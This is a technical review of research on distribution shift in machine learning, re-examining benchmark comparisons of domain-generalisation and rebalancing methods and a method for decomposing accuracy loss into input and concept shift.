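Lin and colleagues reject the common practice of defining out-of-distribution data by new classes, because a model that accepts any word has no fixed list of classes, so nobody can say with confidence which ones are new. Their two categories still resemble existing types of shift. The cake-shaped skateboard has a rare or unseen attribute value. The overlooked book is more like the annotation shift of Castro and colleagues, because the people who wrote the captions mentioned only the main objects, while the benchmark's annotators marked everything. If so, the relation between picture and text has changed, even if the pictures haven't.

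Yang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models*, a survey of large pretrained models, keep the familiar division into detection, generalisation and adaptation. Under adaptation, they list further training along with the less familiar methods of putting examples into the prompt, retrieving relevant documents and editing what a model has stored. With such methods, a user can supply information about the new environment when making a query. A hospital that includes five of its own labelled reports in a prompt is no longer testing domain generalisation, because the model has seen labelled data from the test environment without being retrained.

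## Does the type of shift predict which training method helps?

Ye and colleagues suggest that their two types of shift can guide a developer's choice of training method. Four large studies have compared methods across several types of shift.

| Study | Methods | Datasets | Models trained | Main measure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ye and colleagues | 16 | 7 | About 15,000 | Accuracy in the test environment |
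| Wiles and colleagues | 19 | 6 | Over 85,000 | Accuracy, mostly on balanced test data |
| Yang and colleagues | 20 | 12 | Over 10,000 | Accuracy on the worst group |
| Jeon and colleagues | 26 | 8 | Over 100,000 | Accuracy, mostly on balanced test data |

(The first total is a calculation from 16 methods, 16 test environments, 20 random settings and three repetitions.)

The studies seem to contradict one another. Ye and Yang and their colleagues found that methods that help under one type of shift fail under another. Wiles and colleagues found that the best method changes from dataset to dataset even within one type of shift. Jeon and colleagues found that a method that helps with one shift tends to help with the others.

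### A crossover between two groups of datasets

Ye and colleagues compared ERM with 15 specialised methods on four datasets dominated by diversity shift (PACS, Office-Home, Terra Incognita and Camelyon17) and three dominated by correlation shift (Colored MNIST, CelebA and NICO). They used ResNet-18, a small network, on every dataset except Colored MNIST because they expected the differences between methods to be larger in small networks.

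A method earns one point on a dataset if its accuracy is above ERM's error bar and loses one if its accuracy is below the bar. Its ranking score is the sum of these points over a group of datasets. The table shows the five methods whose scores change sign between the two groups, along with ERM and IRM. RSC hides the features that the network relies on most, so the network has to learn others. SagNet is designed to make the network ignore style. As in earlier experiments, MMD aligns features across environments, VREx penalises differences in loss between environments, and Group DRO concentrates on the group with the highest loss.

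| Method | Diversity score | Average of 4 datasets | Correlation score | Colored MNIST | CelebA | NICO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RSC | +2 | 71.1% | −1 | 28.6% | 85.9% | 74.3% |
| MMD | +2 | 69.7% | −1 | 50.7% | 86.0% | 68.9% |
| SagNet | +1 | 70.4% | −2 | 30.5% | 85.8% | 69.8% |
| ERM | 0 | 70.5% | 0 | 29.9% | 87.2% | 72.1% |
| IRM | −1 | 70.3% | 0 | 60.2% | 85.4% | 73.3% |
| VREx | −1 | 70.0% | +1 | 56.3% | 87.3% | 71.5% |
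| Group DRO | −1 | 68.9% | +1 | 32.5% | 87.5% | 71.0% |

RSC, MMD and SagNet score above ERM under diversity shift and below it under correlation shift. VREx and Group DRO do the reverse. None of the 15 methods scores above ERM under both types of shift. If this pattern is real, a developer could measure the shift to decide which methods to try.

### How much of the crossover survives

The scoring rule makes the pattern look stronger than it is. ERM's error bar on PACS is ±0.0, so every other method gains or loses a point there. CORAL gains a point for 81.6% against ERM's 81.5%, even though CORAL's own error bar is ±0.6, and RSC gains the same for 82.8%. On NICO, ERM's error bar is ±1.6, so a difference of 1.5 percentage points would not affect a method's score.

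The rule also ignores the size of gains and losses. MMD beat ERM by 0.2 points on PACS, 0.5 on Office-Home and 0.2 on Camelyon17, but lost to it by 4.3 on Terra Incognita. Its score is +2, the joint highest under diversity shift, although its average accuracy is lower than ERM's. SagNet's average is also slightly lower, so RSC is the only one of the three apparent winners with a higher average than ERM.

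A stricter rule would take both methods' errors into account and count a difference only if it is larger than

$$2\sqrt{s_{\text{ERM}}^2+s_{\text{method}}^2}$$

where $s$ is the standard error of each accuracy. Applying this to the published figures gives the following scores.

| Method | Diversity, original | Diversity, stricter | Correlation, original | Correlation, stricter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
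| RSC | +2 | +1 | −1 | −1 |
| MMD | +2 | 0 | −1 | +1 |
| SagNet | +1 | 0 | −2 | 0 |
| VREx | −1 | +1 | +1 | +1 |
| Group DRO | −1 | −1 | +1 | +1 |

Only RSC and Group DRO still cross over. VREx now beats ERM in both groups, and MMD does better under correlation shift than under diversity shift. These scores are also rough, because each standard error comes from three repetitions and several results barely pass the threshold, such as the 0.3-point lead on PACS that gives VREx its new point under diversity shift. Even so, a pattern that changes this much after a reasonable change to the scoring rule is weak evidence for choosing a method.

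Another problem is that the successes under correlation shift all come from Colored MNIST. VREx and Group DRO are within ERM's error bar on both CelebA and NICO. In 30 comparisons with ERM on those two datasets (15 methods on each), the only specialised method to win a point was RSC, on NICO, and RSC is supposed to be the method for diversity shift. Without Colored MNIST, RSC, VREx, Group DRO and ERM all have a correlation score of zero.

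Even on Colored MNIST, some of the gains mean little, because random guessing would be right half the time. Group DRO earned its point by raising accuracy from 29.9% to 32.5%, which is still far worse than guessing. MMD's 50.7% is about as good as guessing, and only VREx and IRM clearly do better.

Model selection also differs between the two groups. Ye and colleagues used held-out training data for PACS, Office-Home and Terra Incognita, and data from the test environment for Colored MNIST and CelebA. For Camelyon17 and NICO, they used a separate validation set that matched neither the training nor the test data. These choices were sensible, because a model that exploits a spurious correlation scores very well on held-out training data. But the type of shift and the selection rule change together, so the experiment can't separate their effects.

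The performance of these methods depends heavily on the selection rule. *The Two Dimensions of Worst-case Training and Their Integrated Effect* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2022) reproduces DomainBed results for Colored MNIST, averaged over the dataset's three environments. With training-domain validation, VREx scored 51.8% and Group DRO 52.1%, compared with 51.5% for ERM. A developer without labelled data from the new environment would therefore gain almost nothing by choosing the methods that Ye and colleagues' scores favour for correlation shift.

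Ye and colleagues caution that the ranking score does not show whether one algorithm is definitely better than another, and that it is unclear whether there is any compelling pattern across datasets with the same type of shift. They also conclude that current algorithms are still largely vulnerable to spurious correlations. Across the 15 specialised methods, the scores for diversity shift and correlation shift are almost uncorrelated (about −0.1), so a method's score on one type of shift barely predicts its score on the other. A general trade-off between the two types would produce a strongly negative correlation.

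Ye and colleagues also trained models on ImageNet and tested them on ImageNet-V2, a pair outside the seven datasets. ERM scored 32.4%, CORAL 31.9%, SagNet 31.0% and RSC 28.3%. RSC, the best of the four under diversity shift, was the worst here. They expected this because they had measured a large correlation shift between the two datasets. Their later estimate is close to zero, so there is now little reason to attribute RSC's poor result to correlation shift.

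### Rebalancing depends on what is unbalanced

Yang and colleagues provide the clearest evidence that the type of shift matters. They split each network into a feature extractor, which turns an input into a list of numbers, and a classifier, which turns those numbers into a label. They then trained each part either normally or on rebalanced data, in which small groups count as much as large ones. When a dataset had no recorded attributes, they balanced the classes instead.

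The table shows the change in worst-group accuracy compared with ERM, in percentage points. Each dataset counts towards its dominant type of shift.

| Dominant type of shift | Rebalanced classifier | Rebalanced feature extractor |
|---|---|---|
| Class imbalance | +11.9 | −0.2 |
| Spurious correlations | +8.1 | −0.3 |
| Attribute imbalance | 0.0 | +1.1 |
| Attribute generalisation | −0.4 | −0.4 |

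On every dataset in Ye and colleagues' comparison except Colored MNIST, the best method beat ERM by at most 2.2 points, so gains of 8.1 and 11.9 points are large. They make sense because a classifier trained on 95% healthy examples will usually label a scan healthy when it is unsure. Rebalancing removes this bias, much as the standard correction for label shift does, without requiring the network to learn new features. But rebalancing can't supply examples of an attribute value that never occurs in training.

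Results for individual datasets show that the explanation differs slightly from what the four types suggest. CRT and DFR first train the whole network, then retrain the classifier on rebalanced data. In this comparison, neither the training data nor the validation data included attributes, so methods that normally balance groups had to balance classes instead.

| Dataset | Types of shift | ERM | CRT | DFR |
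|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | Spurious correlation, attribute and class imbalance | 69.1% | 76.3% | 89.0% |
| CelebA | Spurious correlation, class imbalance | 57.6% | 69.6% | 73.7% |
| MetaShift | Spurious correlation | 82.1% | 83.1% | 81.4% |
| CheXpert | Attribute and class imbalance | 41.7% | 74.6% | 75.8% |
| MultiNLI | Attribute imbalance | 66.4% | 65.4% | 63.8% |
| MIMIC-CXR | Attribute imbalance | 68.6% | 68.1% | 67.1% |
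| ImageNetBG | Attribute generalisation | 76.8% | 78.2% | 74.4% |
| Living-17 | Attribute generalisation | 27.7% | 31.1% | 26.3% |

The big gains on datasets with spurious correlations come from Waterbirds and CelebA, which also have unbalanced classes. MetaShift, a set of cat and dog pictures, is the only dataset that Yang and colleagues tag with spurious correlation alone. On MetaShift, CRT gains one point and DFR loses 0.7. Much of the apparent success against spurious correlations could therefore come from correcting for class imbalance, though one dataset is not enough to settle this.

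The failure under attribute generalisation is partly due to the datasets used. ImageNetBG, which changes the backgrounds of ImageNet pictures, and Living-17 have no recorded attributes, and their classes are evidently the same size. Reweighting by class therefore gives every example the same weight, which makes it identical to ERM. Plain reweighting scored exactly the same as ERM on both datasets, 76.8% on ImageNetBG and 27.7% on Living-17.

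Yang and colleagues are slightly too pessimistic when they say that no progress has been made on attribute generalisation. A variant of CRT that weights the examples scored 33.1% on Living-17, 5.4 points above ERM. The classes are already balanced, so this gain must come from something other than rebalancing, perhaps the second round of training.

The negative result for attribute imbalance is more convincing. The best of the 16 alternatives to ERM gained only 0.4 points on MultiNLI, a language dataset, and 0.1 points on MIMIC-CXR, a set of chest X-rays. Rebalancing the feature extractor helped only slightly, which suggests that the network needs better features for rare attribute values. More varied data may provide them, since Yang and colleagues also found that larger pretraining datasets consistently improved worst-group accuracy.

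Yang and colleagues found that models with higher worst-group accuracy tended to have lower worst-case precision. Precision is the share of a model's predictions for a class that are correct, and worst-case precision is the lowest such share across classes. In a medical setting, a rebalanced model may find more cases of a rare disease but raise more false alarms. Whether rebalancing helps under class imbalance therefore depends on which error is worse.

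### Pretraining and augmentation help more widely

Ye and colleagues used the same pretrained network and image augmentation for nearly all their methods. The other two studies treat pretraining and augmentation as methods to compare, which leads to different conclusions.

Wiles and colleagues did find some patterns by type of shift. Under spurious correlation, the most consistent method was CycleGAN, a network that learns to change one attribute of a picture and leave the rest alone. If nearly all hearts in the training data are red, CycleGAN can turn some of them blue, which breaks the correlation. Under low-data drift, pretraining on ImageNet worked best overall. Under unseen data shift, pretraining and the standard ImageNet augmentation worked best.

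Within a type, however, the best method depended on the dataset. Under unseen data shift, pretraining worked best on the four simpler datasets of objects and shapes. Augmentation and DANN, which trains features that don't reveal which environment a picture came from, worked best on the tumour dataset, Camelyon17. On the wildlife photographs of iWildCam, it worked best to change the architecture to a vision transformer or even a plain fully connected network.

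The effects of augmentations varied just as much. Random changes of colour were essential on two of the simple datasets but harmful on Camelyon17, presumably because the colour of a stained cell carries information about it. Inverting the colours helped on dSprites and Shapes3D but did harm on three other datasets. Wiles and colleagues conclude that an augmentation helps if it imitates a way the pictures really vary. To apply that rule, a developer needs to know what has changed, not just the type of shift.

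Wiles and colleagues tested two unseen data shifts on the same dSprites pictures, and the choice of method mattered in only one. When they left some colours out of training and asked for the shape, some methods did better than others. Every method was almost perfect when they left out some shapes and asked for the colour, probably because colour is so easy to recognise that no network needs to use shape.

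Wiles and colleagues found that the ranking of methods also depended on the size of the training set. When it was small, hand-designed augmentations did poorly, while pretraining and CycleGAN held up better. Noisy labels had little effect on the methods' relative performance. Wiles and colleagues write that the best method can't be chosen in advance from the dataset alone.

Jeon and colleagues reached a more optimistic conclusion. They tested single and combined shifts on five controlled datasets, where they set the attribute proportions, and on three real datasets (iWildCam, fMoW satellite images, and Camelyon17). The table gives average accuracies for each family of methods.

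| Methods | Controlled, no pretraining | Controlled, pretrained | Real, pretrained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain ResNet-18 | 62.4% | 81.5% | 61.6% |
| Plain ResNet-50 | 60.1% | 82.6% | 67.8% |
| Augmentation | 69.8% | 83.7% | 68.3% |
| Removing spurious correlations | 64.7% | 77.8% | 61.5% |
| Protecting the worst group | 61.6% | 78.5% | 63.3% |
| Generalising from one domain | 63.2% | 80.7% | 67.8% |
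| IRM and similar methods | 60.5% | 81.0% | 63.9% |
| General models without training on the task | — | 82.3% | 32.2% |

Augmentation is the best family of trained methods in the first two columns, and pretraining adds about 19 points to the plain ResNet-18 on the controlled datasets. Jeon and colleagues also compared the gains under each type of shift and concluded that methods which improve generalisation under one shift tend to do so under others, even if they were designed for only one.

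A likely reason is that these methods make a network better in general. The augmentations also raised accuracy when training and test data had the same distribution, so their benefit can't be specific to a shift. The controlled training sets contain only 49 to 1,600 pictures, which a network can easily memorise, so anything that prevents memorising should help under every shift. This explanation is a conjecture, and it fits poorly with the finding of Wiles and colleagues that hand-designed augmentations do worse when data are scarce.

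Pretraining also changes which specialised methods help, even when the shifts are the same. PnD, a method that detects and removes spurious correlations, was 5.7 points more accurate than the plain ResNet-18 on the controlled datasets when both started from scratch, but 3.9 points less accurate when both started from pretrained weights.

The results on real datasets also need caution because IRM and the augmentation methods probably ran on ResNet-50, although Jeon and colleagues state that all the methods use ResNet-18. On iWildCam, they list 11,640 MiB of memory for these methods, the same as for the plain ResNet-50, but 3,274 MiB for the plain ResNet-18. Compared with a plain ResNet-50, the average gain from augmentation on real data shrinks from 6.7 points to 0.5.

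### Models that never saw the training set

The last row of the table covers seven general models, including CLIP, LLaVA-1.5 and GPT-4o, which Jeon and colleagues used for zero-shot classification, meaning without training them on the task. These models were trained on other data, so the shifts in the training sets Jeon and colleagues built can't affect them. Their accuracy on a test set is the same whatever the type of shift.

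The general models are therefore a useful baseline. Under every shift that included a spurious correlation, most of the pretrained and specially trained methods did worse than the general models. Under low-data drift, unseen data shift or both together, most did better. So in this study, the type of shift predicted whether it was worth using the training set. If the training data contain a strong misleading correlation, a model that does not use those data may be the better choice.

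That advice holds only for tasks the general model can already do. GPT-4o averaged 82.6% on the controlled datasets but 45.2% on the real ones. On Camelyon17, it scored 58.1%, and both versions of CLIP scored 50.0%, the same as guessing. Fine-tuning made a large difference, as the table shows.

| Model | iWildCam before | iWildCam after | Camelyon17 before | Camelyon17 after | fMoW before | fMoW after |
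|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5 | 4.6% | 91.1% | 51.1% | 95.3% | 16.3% | 72.7% |
| Phi-3.5-vision | 9.9% | 91.2% | 66.7% | 93.4% | 10.9% | 77.0% |
| InstructBLIP | 1.9% | 12.1% | 68.0% | 99.9% | 18.2% | 41.2% |

After fine-tuning, LLaVA-1.5 and Phi-3.5-vision averaged about 86% and 87% on the three real datasets. The best of the smaller networks, a pretrained vision transformer, averaged 70.9%. The starting model therefore mattered far more than which method designed for a particular shift was used.

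The zero-shot scores depend heavily on how the prompt is worded. LLaVA-1.5 scored 49.0% on dSprites with one prompt and 86.4% with another, and Jeon and colleagues report the best result for each dataset. But these models date from 2024 or earlier, so current ones may well do better on the real datasets.

### Why the studies disagree

Much of the conflict comes from comparing different training methods. Pretraining and augmentation give a network more to learn from, so they can help under many shifts. Rebalancing only changes how much each example counts, so it can help only if the training data are unbalanced in a way that matters at test time. Both findings can be true, because Jeon and colleagues saw mostly the effects of pretraining and augmentation, while Yang and colleagues saw mostly the effects of rebalancing.

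The baselines also differ. Wiles and colleagues sampled rare combinations of attributes more often even when training their plain networks, so their baseline already includes a form of the rebalancing that produced the largest gains for Yang and colleagues. Most of the networks that Ye and colleagues tested were pretrained, so those networks' scores already include the benefit of pretraining, which produced the largest gains in Jeon and colleagues' table.

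The choice of metric can also reverse a result. Suppose a test set has four equally large groups, and a new method raises accuracy by eight points on the weakest group but lowers it by three points on each of the others. Worst-group accuracy rises by up to eight points, while average accuracy falls by a quarter of a point. The method would be a clear success under Yang and colleagues' metric but a slight failure under the metric used in the other three studies.

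Finally, the methods used different information. CycleGAN needs the attribute it changes to be identified, and IRM needs each example to be labeled with its environment. Yang and colleagues' main comparison provides neither, so it leaves out IRM, CORAL and MMD. When they supplied attributes for the training data, Group DRO improved greatly, while ERM, which can't use them, did not.

Some conclusions hold in more than one study. Pretraining usually helps under every type of shift tested, although Wiles and colleagues found exceptions on Camelyon17 and iWildCam. Methods that try to learn invariant features seldom beat well-tuned ERM by much on realistic data, whatever the type of shift. Rebalancing the classifier helps a lot when the classes are unbalanced, a result that comes mainly from Yang and colleagues but also follows from how the method works.

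Measuring diversity and correlation shift may tell a developer which specialised algorithm to use, but this is still a conjecture. A fair test would build both shifts from the same pictures, use the same selection rule for both, and repeat the comparison often enough to detect differences of one or two points. Wiles and colleagues and Jeon and colleagues come closest to this design, but they use different types of shift, and neither supports a simple table matching shifts to methods.

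### Methods built for both dimensions

Ye and colleagues left open whether any algorithm can do well under both of their shifts. Huang and colleagues tried to build one from the winners of the two groups. RSC, the best method under diversity shift, makes features harder to use. VREx, the best under correlation shift, puts more emphasis on examples with a high loss. Their method, W2D ("worst-case along two dimensions"), does both:

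1. Run a batch of training examples through the network and compute the loss of each.
2. Keep only the examples with the highest losses, between 10% and 50% of the batch.
3. Hide the features that the network relies on most for these examples, as RSC does, and update the network.
4. For the last 20% to 40% of training, skip the selection and use whole batches, so that the network also learns from examples that were never hard enough to be chosen.

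In outline, the method looks for the network with the lowest loss under the worst choice of both weights and hidden features:

$$\min_{e,\,d}\ \max_{w}\ \sum_i w_i\ \max_{m_i}\ \ell\big(d(m_i\odot e(x_i)),\,y_i\big),\qquad \sum_i w_i=1$$

Here $e$ is the feature extractor, $d$ the classifier, $w_i$ the weight of example $i$, and $m_i$ a list of ones and zeros that keeps some features and deletes others.

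W2D scored +3 under diversity shift and +1 under correlation shift, and was the only method in the comparison to score above zero in both groups. It averaged 71.7% under diversity shift, compared with 70.5% for ERM. The +1 comes from Colored MNIST, where W2D reached 31.0% and ERM 29.9%, both much worse than guessing. Under the stricter rule above, W2D's scores would be +1 and 0. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that W2D doesn't beat ERM by a statistically significant margin on CelebA or NICO.

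They also tested the two halves of W2D separately, and the results don't fit the theory very well. Selecting hard examples is supposed to help with correlation shift, yet it raised accuracy from 81.5% to 82.2% on PACS, which mainly has diversity shift. On CelebA, which mainly has correlation shift, it lowered accuracy from 86.3% to 85.8% with training-domain validation and raised it from 87.2% to 87.4% with test-domain validation. These differences are small and provide no evidence that each half handles its own type of shift.

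A modified version did far better on Colored MNIST. Huang and colleagues first train a classifier for a few epochs, long enough for it to learn to rely on colour. They then freeze it and use its mistakes to choose training examples for a second classifier. Most of these mistakes are digits whose colour doesn't match the label, as in the hardest test environment. The second classifier averaged 70.8% over the three environments with training-domain validation, 19.3 points above ERM. This works because the test environment reverses the correlation between colour and label, which a developer would rarely know in advance. Huang and colleagues attribute the gain to a special property of the dataset and recommend testing on a range of correlations instead of only the most extreme reversal.

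General improvements to training can again help almost as much as specialised methods. When Huang and colleagues averaged the network's weights from different points late in training (stochastic weight averaging), ERM's accuracy on PACS rose from 81.5% to 82.5%, close to the 82.8% that RSC reached without averaging. W2D also improved with averaging, to 84.7%, so the gains from the two kinds of improvement can add up.

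Huang and colleagues also argue that DomainBed was unfair to some of these methods. Its random settings could delete up to half the features in RSC and then apply dropout, which deletes more at random. The settings could also include batches of only eight examples, which gives methods like Group DRO few examples from which to pick hard ones. These objections are reasonable, so some of the disagreement between benchmarks may come from tuning rather than the type of shift.

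### A newer test on tables

The comparison by Dimitriadis and colleagues suggests that the form of the model can matter, not just the training method. Their model of smooth curves ranked 11th of 29 on 100 ordinary regression datasets. But when the test data came from held-out regions, its accuracy fell by less than LightGBM's on 18 of 22 datasets, with a median advantage of 0.12 in $R^2$.

A developer who expects inputs from a missing region might therefore prefer a model that would not perform best without a shift. A classification of shifts is supposed to provide this kind of advice. However, Dimitriadis and colleagues excluded 18 of their original 40 datasets, including 13 on which neither model did better than predicting the average in the missing region. They also didn't test correlation shift, where a smooth model could fit a misleading relationship as easily as a true one.

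## Does the type of shift predict how badly a model fails?

A developer who can't tell which method will help might still want to know in advance how much accuracy a model will lose under a shift. Ye and colleagues write that the size of a diversity or correlation shift indicates which algorithms are more likely to do well, but not how hard it is to generalise. Their results for ERM support this.

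| Dataset | Main type of shift | Estimated size (2022) | ERM accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Camelyon17 | Diversity | 1.07 | 94.7% |
| Terra Incognita | Diversity | 0.92 | 42.6% |
| PACS | Diversity | 0.81 | 81.5% |
| Office-Home | Diversity | 0.17 | 63.3% |
| Colored MNIST | Correlation | 0.55 | 29.9% |
| CelebA | Correlation | 0.29 | 87.2% |
| NICO | Correlation | 0.24 | 72.1% |

Camelyon17 has the largest measured shift and the highest accuracy. This comparison is crude because Camelyon17 has two classes and Office-Home has 65, so the tasks would differ in difficulty even without a shift. But even in a fairer comparison, the size of a shift would not be enough to predict the harm, because a shift only harms a model that relies on what has changed.

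### Size and reliance

Colored MNIST shows how size and reliance combine. Suppose colour agrees with the label for 90% of the digits in training and 10% at test. A model follows colour for a random share $r$ of the digits and shape for the rest, and its predictions from shape are right with probability $a$. Then

$$\text{training accuracy}=(1-r)\,a+0.9\,r,\qquad\text{test accuracy}=(1-r)\,a+0.1\,r$$

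The difference is $0.8\,r$, where 0.8 is the correlation shift in the data and $r$ depends on the model. On the same data, a model that ignores colour ($r = 0$) loses nothing, while a model that uses only colour ($r = 1$) loses 80 points.

Reliance on colour can also change abruptly. Shape predicts the label correctly 75% of the time, so the predictor that is most accurate in training follows colour only if colour does better than that. If colour is right 74% of the time in training and 26% at test, the correlation shift is 0.48, and this predictor follows shape and loses no accuracy. If the figures are 76% and 24%, the shift is 0.52, and the predictor follows colour and loses 52 percentage points.

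Tests on clinical data gave similar results. *An Empirical Framework for Domain Generalization in Clinical Settings* (2021) describes experiments that added artificial spurious correlations to the data and reversed them at test. When the correlation was extreme, ERM relied on it completely and did worse than chance. Specialised methods significantly outperformed ERM only in such cases, and even then they did far worse than a model trained on data without the correlation.

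Real networks probably don't switch as sharply as the ideal predictor, because they learn the real signal imperfectly and a weak clue can still help. Bissoto and colleagues tested this in *Even Small Correlation and Diversity Shifts Pose Dataset-Bias Issues*, using skin-cancer images with annotated artefacts and the pictures with coloured squares described earlier. Their models learned spurious correlations even when these were weak in the training data. They also learned features of the disease itself, but still used the spurious ones whenever the test images contained them.

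More surprisingly, they found that diversity shift could make models rely *less* on the spurious features, even though a model might be expected to rely more on a shortcut when the real signal looks unfamiliar. A possible explanation is that the shortcut looks unfamiliar too. The damage from two shifts together isn't simply the sum of the damage from each, so a developer can't predict it by adding two scores.

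### Dividing a loss into three parts

Once a model has failed and some test labels are available, a developer can use the method in *Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift* (Cai, Namkoong and Yadlowsky, 2023) to divide the loss of accuracy between changed inputs and changed $p(y\mid x)$. Let $R_P(x)$ be the model's average error on input $x$ when the labels follow $p(y\mid x)$ from the training distribution $P$, and $R_Q(x)$ its average error when they follow $p(y\mid x)$ from the test distribution $Q$.

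To isolate the effect of $p(y\mid x)$, one has to compare $R_P$ and $R_Q$ on the same inputs. That is possible only for inputs that occur in both environments, since $R_P$ is undefined for inputs that never occur in training. Cai and colleagues therefore introduce a shared distribution $S$, which gives most weight to inputs that are common in both:

$$s(x)\propto\frac{p(x)\,q(x)}{p(x)+q(x)}$$

The increase in error then splits into three terms:

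$$\mathbb{E}_Q[R_Q]-\mathbb{E}_P[R_P]=\underbrace{\mathbb{E}_S[R_P]-\mathbb{E}_P[R_P]}_{\text{harder familiar inputs}}+\underbrace{\mathbb{E}_S[R_Q]-\mathbb{E}_S[R_P]}_{\text{changed }p(y\mid x)}+\underbrace{\mathbb{E}_Q[R_Q]-\mathbb{E}_S[R_Q]}_{\text{new or rare inputs}}$$

Suppose a model learns to predict complications after surgery at one hospital and is then used at another, where the patients are older. These patients are also frailer than their records show, so the same record implies a higher risk than it did at the first hospital.

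| Age group | Share, first hospital | Share, second hospital | Shared distribution | Error, first hospital | Error, second hospital |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Young | 60% | 10% | 26.7% | 5% | 5% |
| Middle-aged | 30% | 30% | 46.7% | 10% | 20% |
| Old | 10% | 60% | 26.7% | 20% | 35% |

The average error is 8.0% at the first hospital and 27.5% at the second, an increase of 19.5 points. Over the shared distribution, the average error is 11.3% using the first hospital's error rates and 20.0% using the second's. The increase therefore splits into 3.3 points from harder but familiar inputs, 8.7 from the changed relationship between inputs and labels, and 7.5 from inputs that were rare in training.

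Each term suggests a different remedy. If the first is large, the developer can reweight the old data to resemble the new patients. If the second is large, the old labels are misleading, so the developer needs to collect labels from the new hospital or add a missing variable such as frailty. If the third is large, the developer should collect more examples of the kinds of patient missing from the training data.

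Nobody has samples from $S$, so Cai and colleagues estimate the middle two averages by weighting the data they do have:

1. Train a second classifier to predict from the inputs which environment an example came from.
2. Weight each training example by its predicted probability of coming from the test data, and each test example by its predicted probability of coming from the training data. (These weights assume equal numbers of each and need adjusting otherwise.)
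3. Calculate the weighted average error in each environment.

A young patient at the first hospital gets a weight of 1/7 and an old one gets 6/7. These weights are probabilities, so they can't exceed 1, while ordinary importance weights can become very large. The method needs labelled examples from both environments, but fewer from the new one than training a new model would require.

### How much the split depends on the method

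Cai and colleagues acknowledge that the boundary between the two input terms is somewhat arbitrary. The share of the loss due to $p(y\mid x)$ also depends on which patients one averages over, and the table lists four values of this share for the same two hospitals.

| Patients used to compare the error rates | Loss due to changed $p(y\mid x)$ | Share of total |
|---|---|---|
| First hospital's | 4.5 points | 23% |
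| Shared distribution | 8.7 points | 44% |
| Shared distribution, using the smaller of $p$ and $q$ | 9.0 points | 46% |
| Second hospital's | 12.0 points | 62% |

Cai and colleagues report that their qualitative conclusions are not very sensitive to the formula for the shared distribution. The two middle rows are consistent with this, but the outer rows differ much more. Whether a loss is attributed "mainly" to one type of shift can therefore depend on the method, at least when the share is near one half.

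To check the method, Cai and colleagues created shifts with known causes in US census data, where the task is to predict whether someone has a job.

- They trained a model on West Virginia without information about education and tested it on Maryland, where people tend to be more educated. Accuracy was 70% in West Virginia and 61% in Maryland. The method attributed much of the loss to $p(y\mid x)$. Adding education and retraining on West Virginia raised accuracy in Maryland to 70%.
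- They trained a model only on people aged 25 or under. It scored 66% on the general population, and the method attributed the loss mostly to inputs that were rare or absent in training. With more data from all ages, accuracy rose to 73%.
- When young people were merely overrepresented, the term for harder familiar inputs was larger. Reweighting the existing data raised accuracy from 69% to 80%.

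These examples show that the diagnosis can lead to a useful remedy, though the causes were simple and the researchers knew them in advance. In the Maryland example, as in the one with smokers and lighters, the concept shift came from a variable missing from the model's inputs.

The type of shift behind a loss can also depend on the model. Cai and colleagues compared ERM with DANN on the FMoW satellite images, dividing the loss according to each network's internal features instead of the raw images. For ERM, most of the loss came from changes in how often the features occurred. DANN, which makes the features of training and test images hard to tell apart, reduced that part as intended. But the part due to a changed relation between features and labels grew, and DANN was no more accurate than ERM on the new images.

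### Which type causes the losses in tables?

In *On the Need for a Language Describing Distribution Shifts*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2023) applied this decomposition to WhyShift, a benchmark of five tabular datasets, three from the US census and two on traffic. The benchmark mostly compares places, such as one state with another. In 80% of the 169 pairs of training and test data where accuracy fell by more than eight points, they attributed the loss mainly to changes in $p(y\mid x)$.

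The exact figure is unclear. The introduction gives 80%, but a later section reports that concept shift accounts for more than half of the loss in 87.2% of the pairs, and for more than 60% of it in 70.2%. Liu and colleagues also give 169 as both the number of all possible pairs in seven settings and the number of pairs with large losses. Many pairs share the same source, such as California, so they are not independent observations. Still, the majority is large enough that these problems are unlikely to reverse it.

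*Rethinking Distribution Shifts* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2023) is a later version of the same work, revised in August 2025. It covers eight datasets and 172 pairs, and concept shift is still the most common type. *LLM Embeddings Improve Test-time Adaptation to Tabular Y|X-Shifts* (Zeng, Liu and colleagues) reached the same conclusion from 7,650 pairs in three tabular datasets. Hongseok Namkoong co-wrote all of these papers and the one that introduced the decomposition, so it would be valuable for an independent team to test the finding with another method.

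Even if concept shift causes most large losses, most concept shifts may still cause only small ones. To find out how often concept shifts cause large losses, we would also need to know how many do little harm. Judging by the seven settings that Liu and colleagues examine most closely, the type of shift seems to be a poor predictor of the size of the loss.

| Training data → test data | Loss in points | Share due to $p(y\mid x)$ |
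|---|---|---|
| Taxi trips, New York → Bogotá | 16.1 | 100% |
| Income, California → Puerto Rico | 10.3 | 89% |
| Moving home, Mississippi → Hawaii | 8.3 | 82% |
| Public health insurance, Nebraska → Louisiana | 16.5 | 62% |
| Road accidents, California → Oregon | 21.6 | 60% |
| Public health insurance, 2010 → 2017 | 6.4 | 13% |
| Income, mostly young → mostly older people | 11.2 | 0% |

An income model's performance fell by 10.3 points when it was moved from California to Puerto Rico, nearly all because of concept shift. It fell by 11.2 points when the mix of ages within California changed, and none of that drop came from concept shift. Across the seven rows, the correlation between the two columns is only about 0.3. Liu and colleagues picked the settings to cover a range of concept shifts and constructed the last one artificially, so these results are an illustration, not an estimate for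 tabular data in general.

The size of the loss also depends on what one counts as a loss. Liu and colleagues use a second measure, relative regret, which compares the model with the best one that could have been trained on the test environment:

$$\text{relative regret}=\frac{\text{test error of the model trained on }P}{\text{lowest test error of any model of the same kind}}-1$$

If a model has a test error of 20% and the best possible model has 10%, the regret is 100%. If the best possible model also has 20%, the regret is zero, however well the first model did in training, because the test population is harder to predict. In five popular tabular comparisons, regret was low when models trained on the largest demographic group were tested on the smallest. Those datasets may therefore be of little use for studying concept shift, even though researchers often use them to study differences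 between groups.

The change in the label distribution may be a simpler predictor than the type of shift. Gardner and colleagues found that it was strongly related to the gap in accuracy between training and test domains on their TableShift benchmark. But a change in label proportions can result from concept shift. If people with the same jobs and education earn less in Puerto Rico than in California, fewer of them pass a given income threshold, so both $p(y\mid x)$ and $p(y)$ change. The two studies therefore don't contradict each other, but Gardner and colleagues' result suggests checking the class proportions before trying anything more elaborate.

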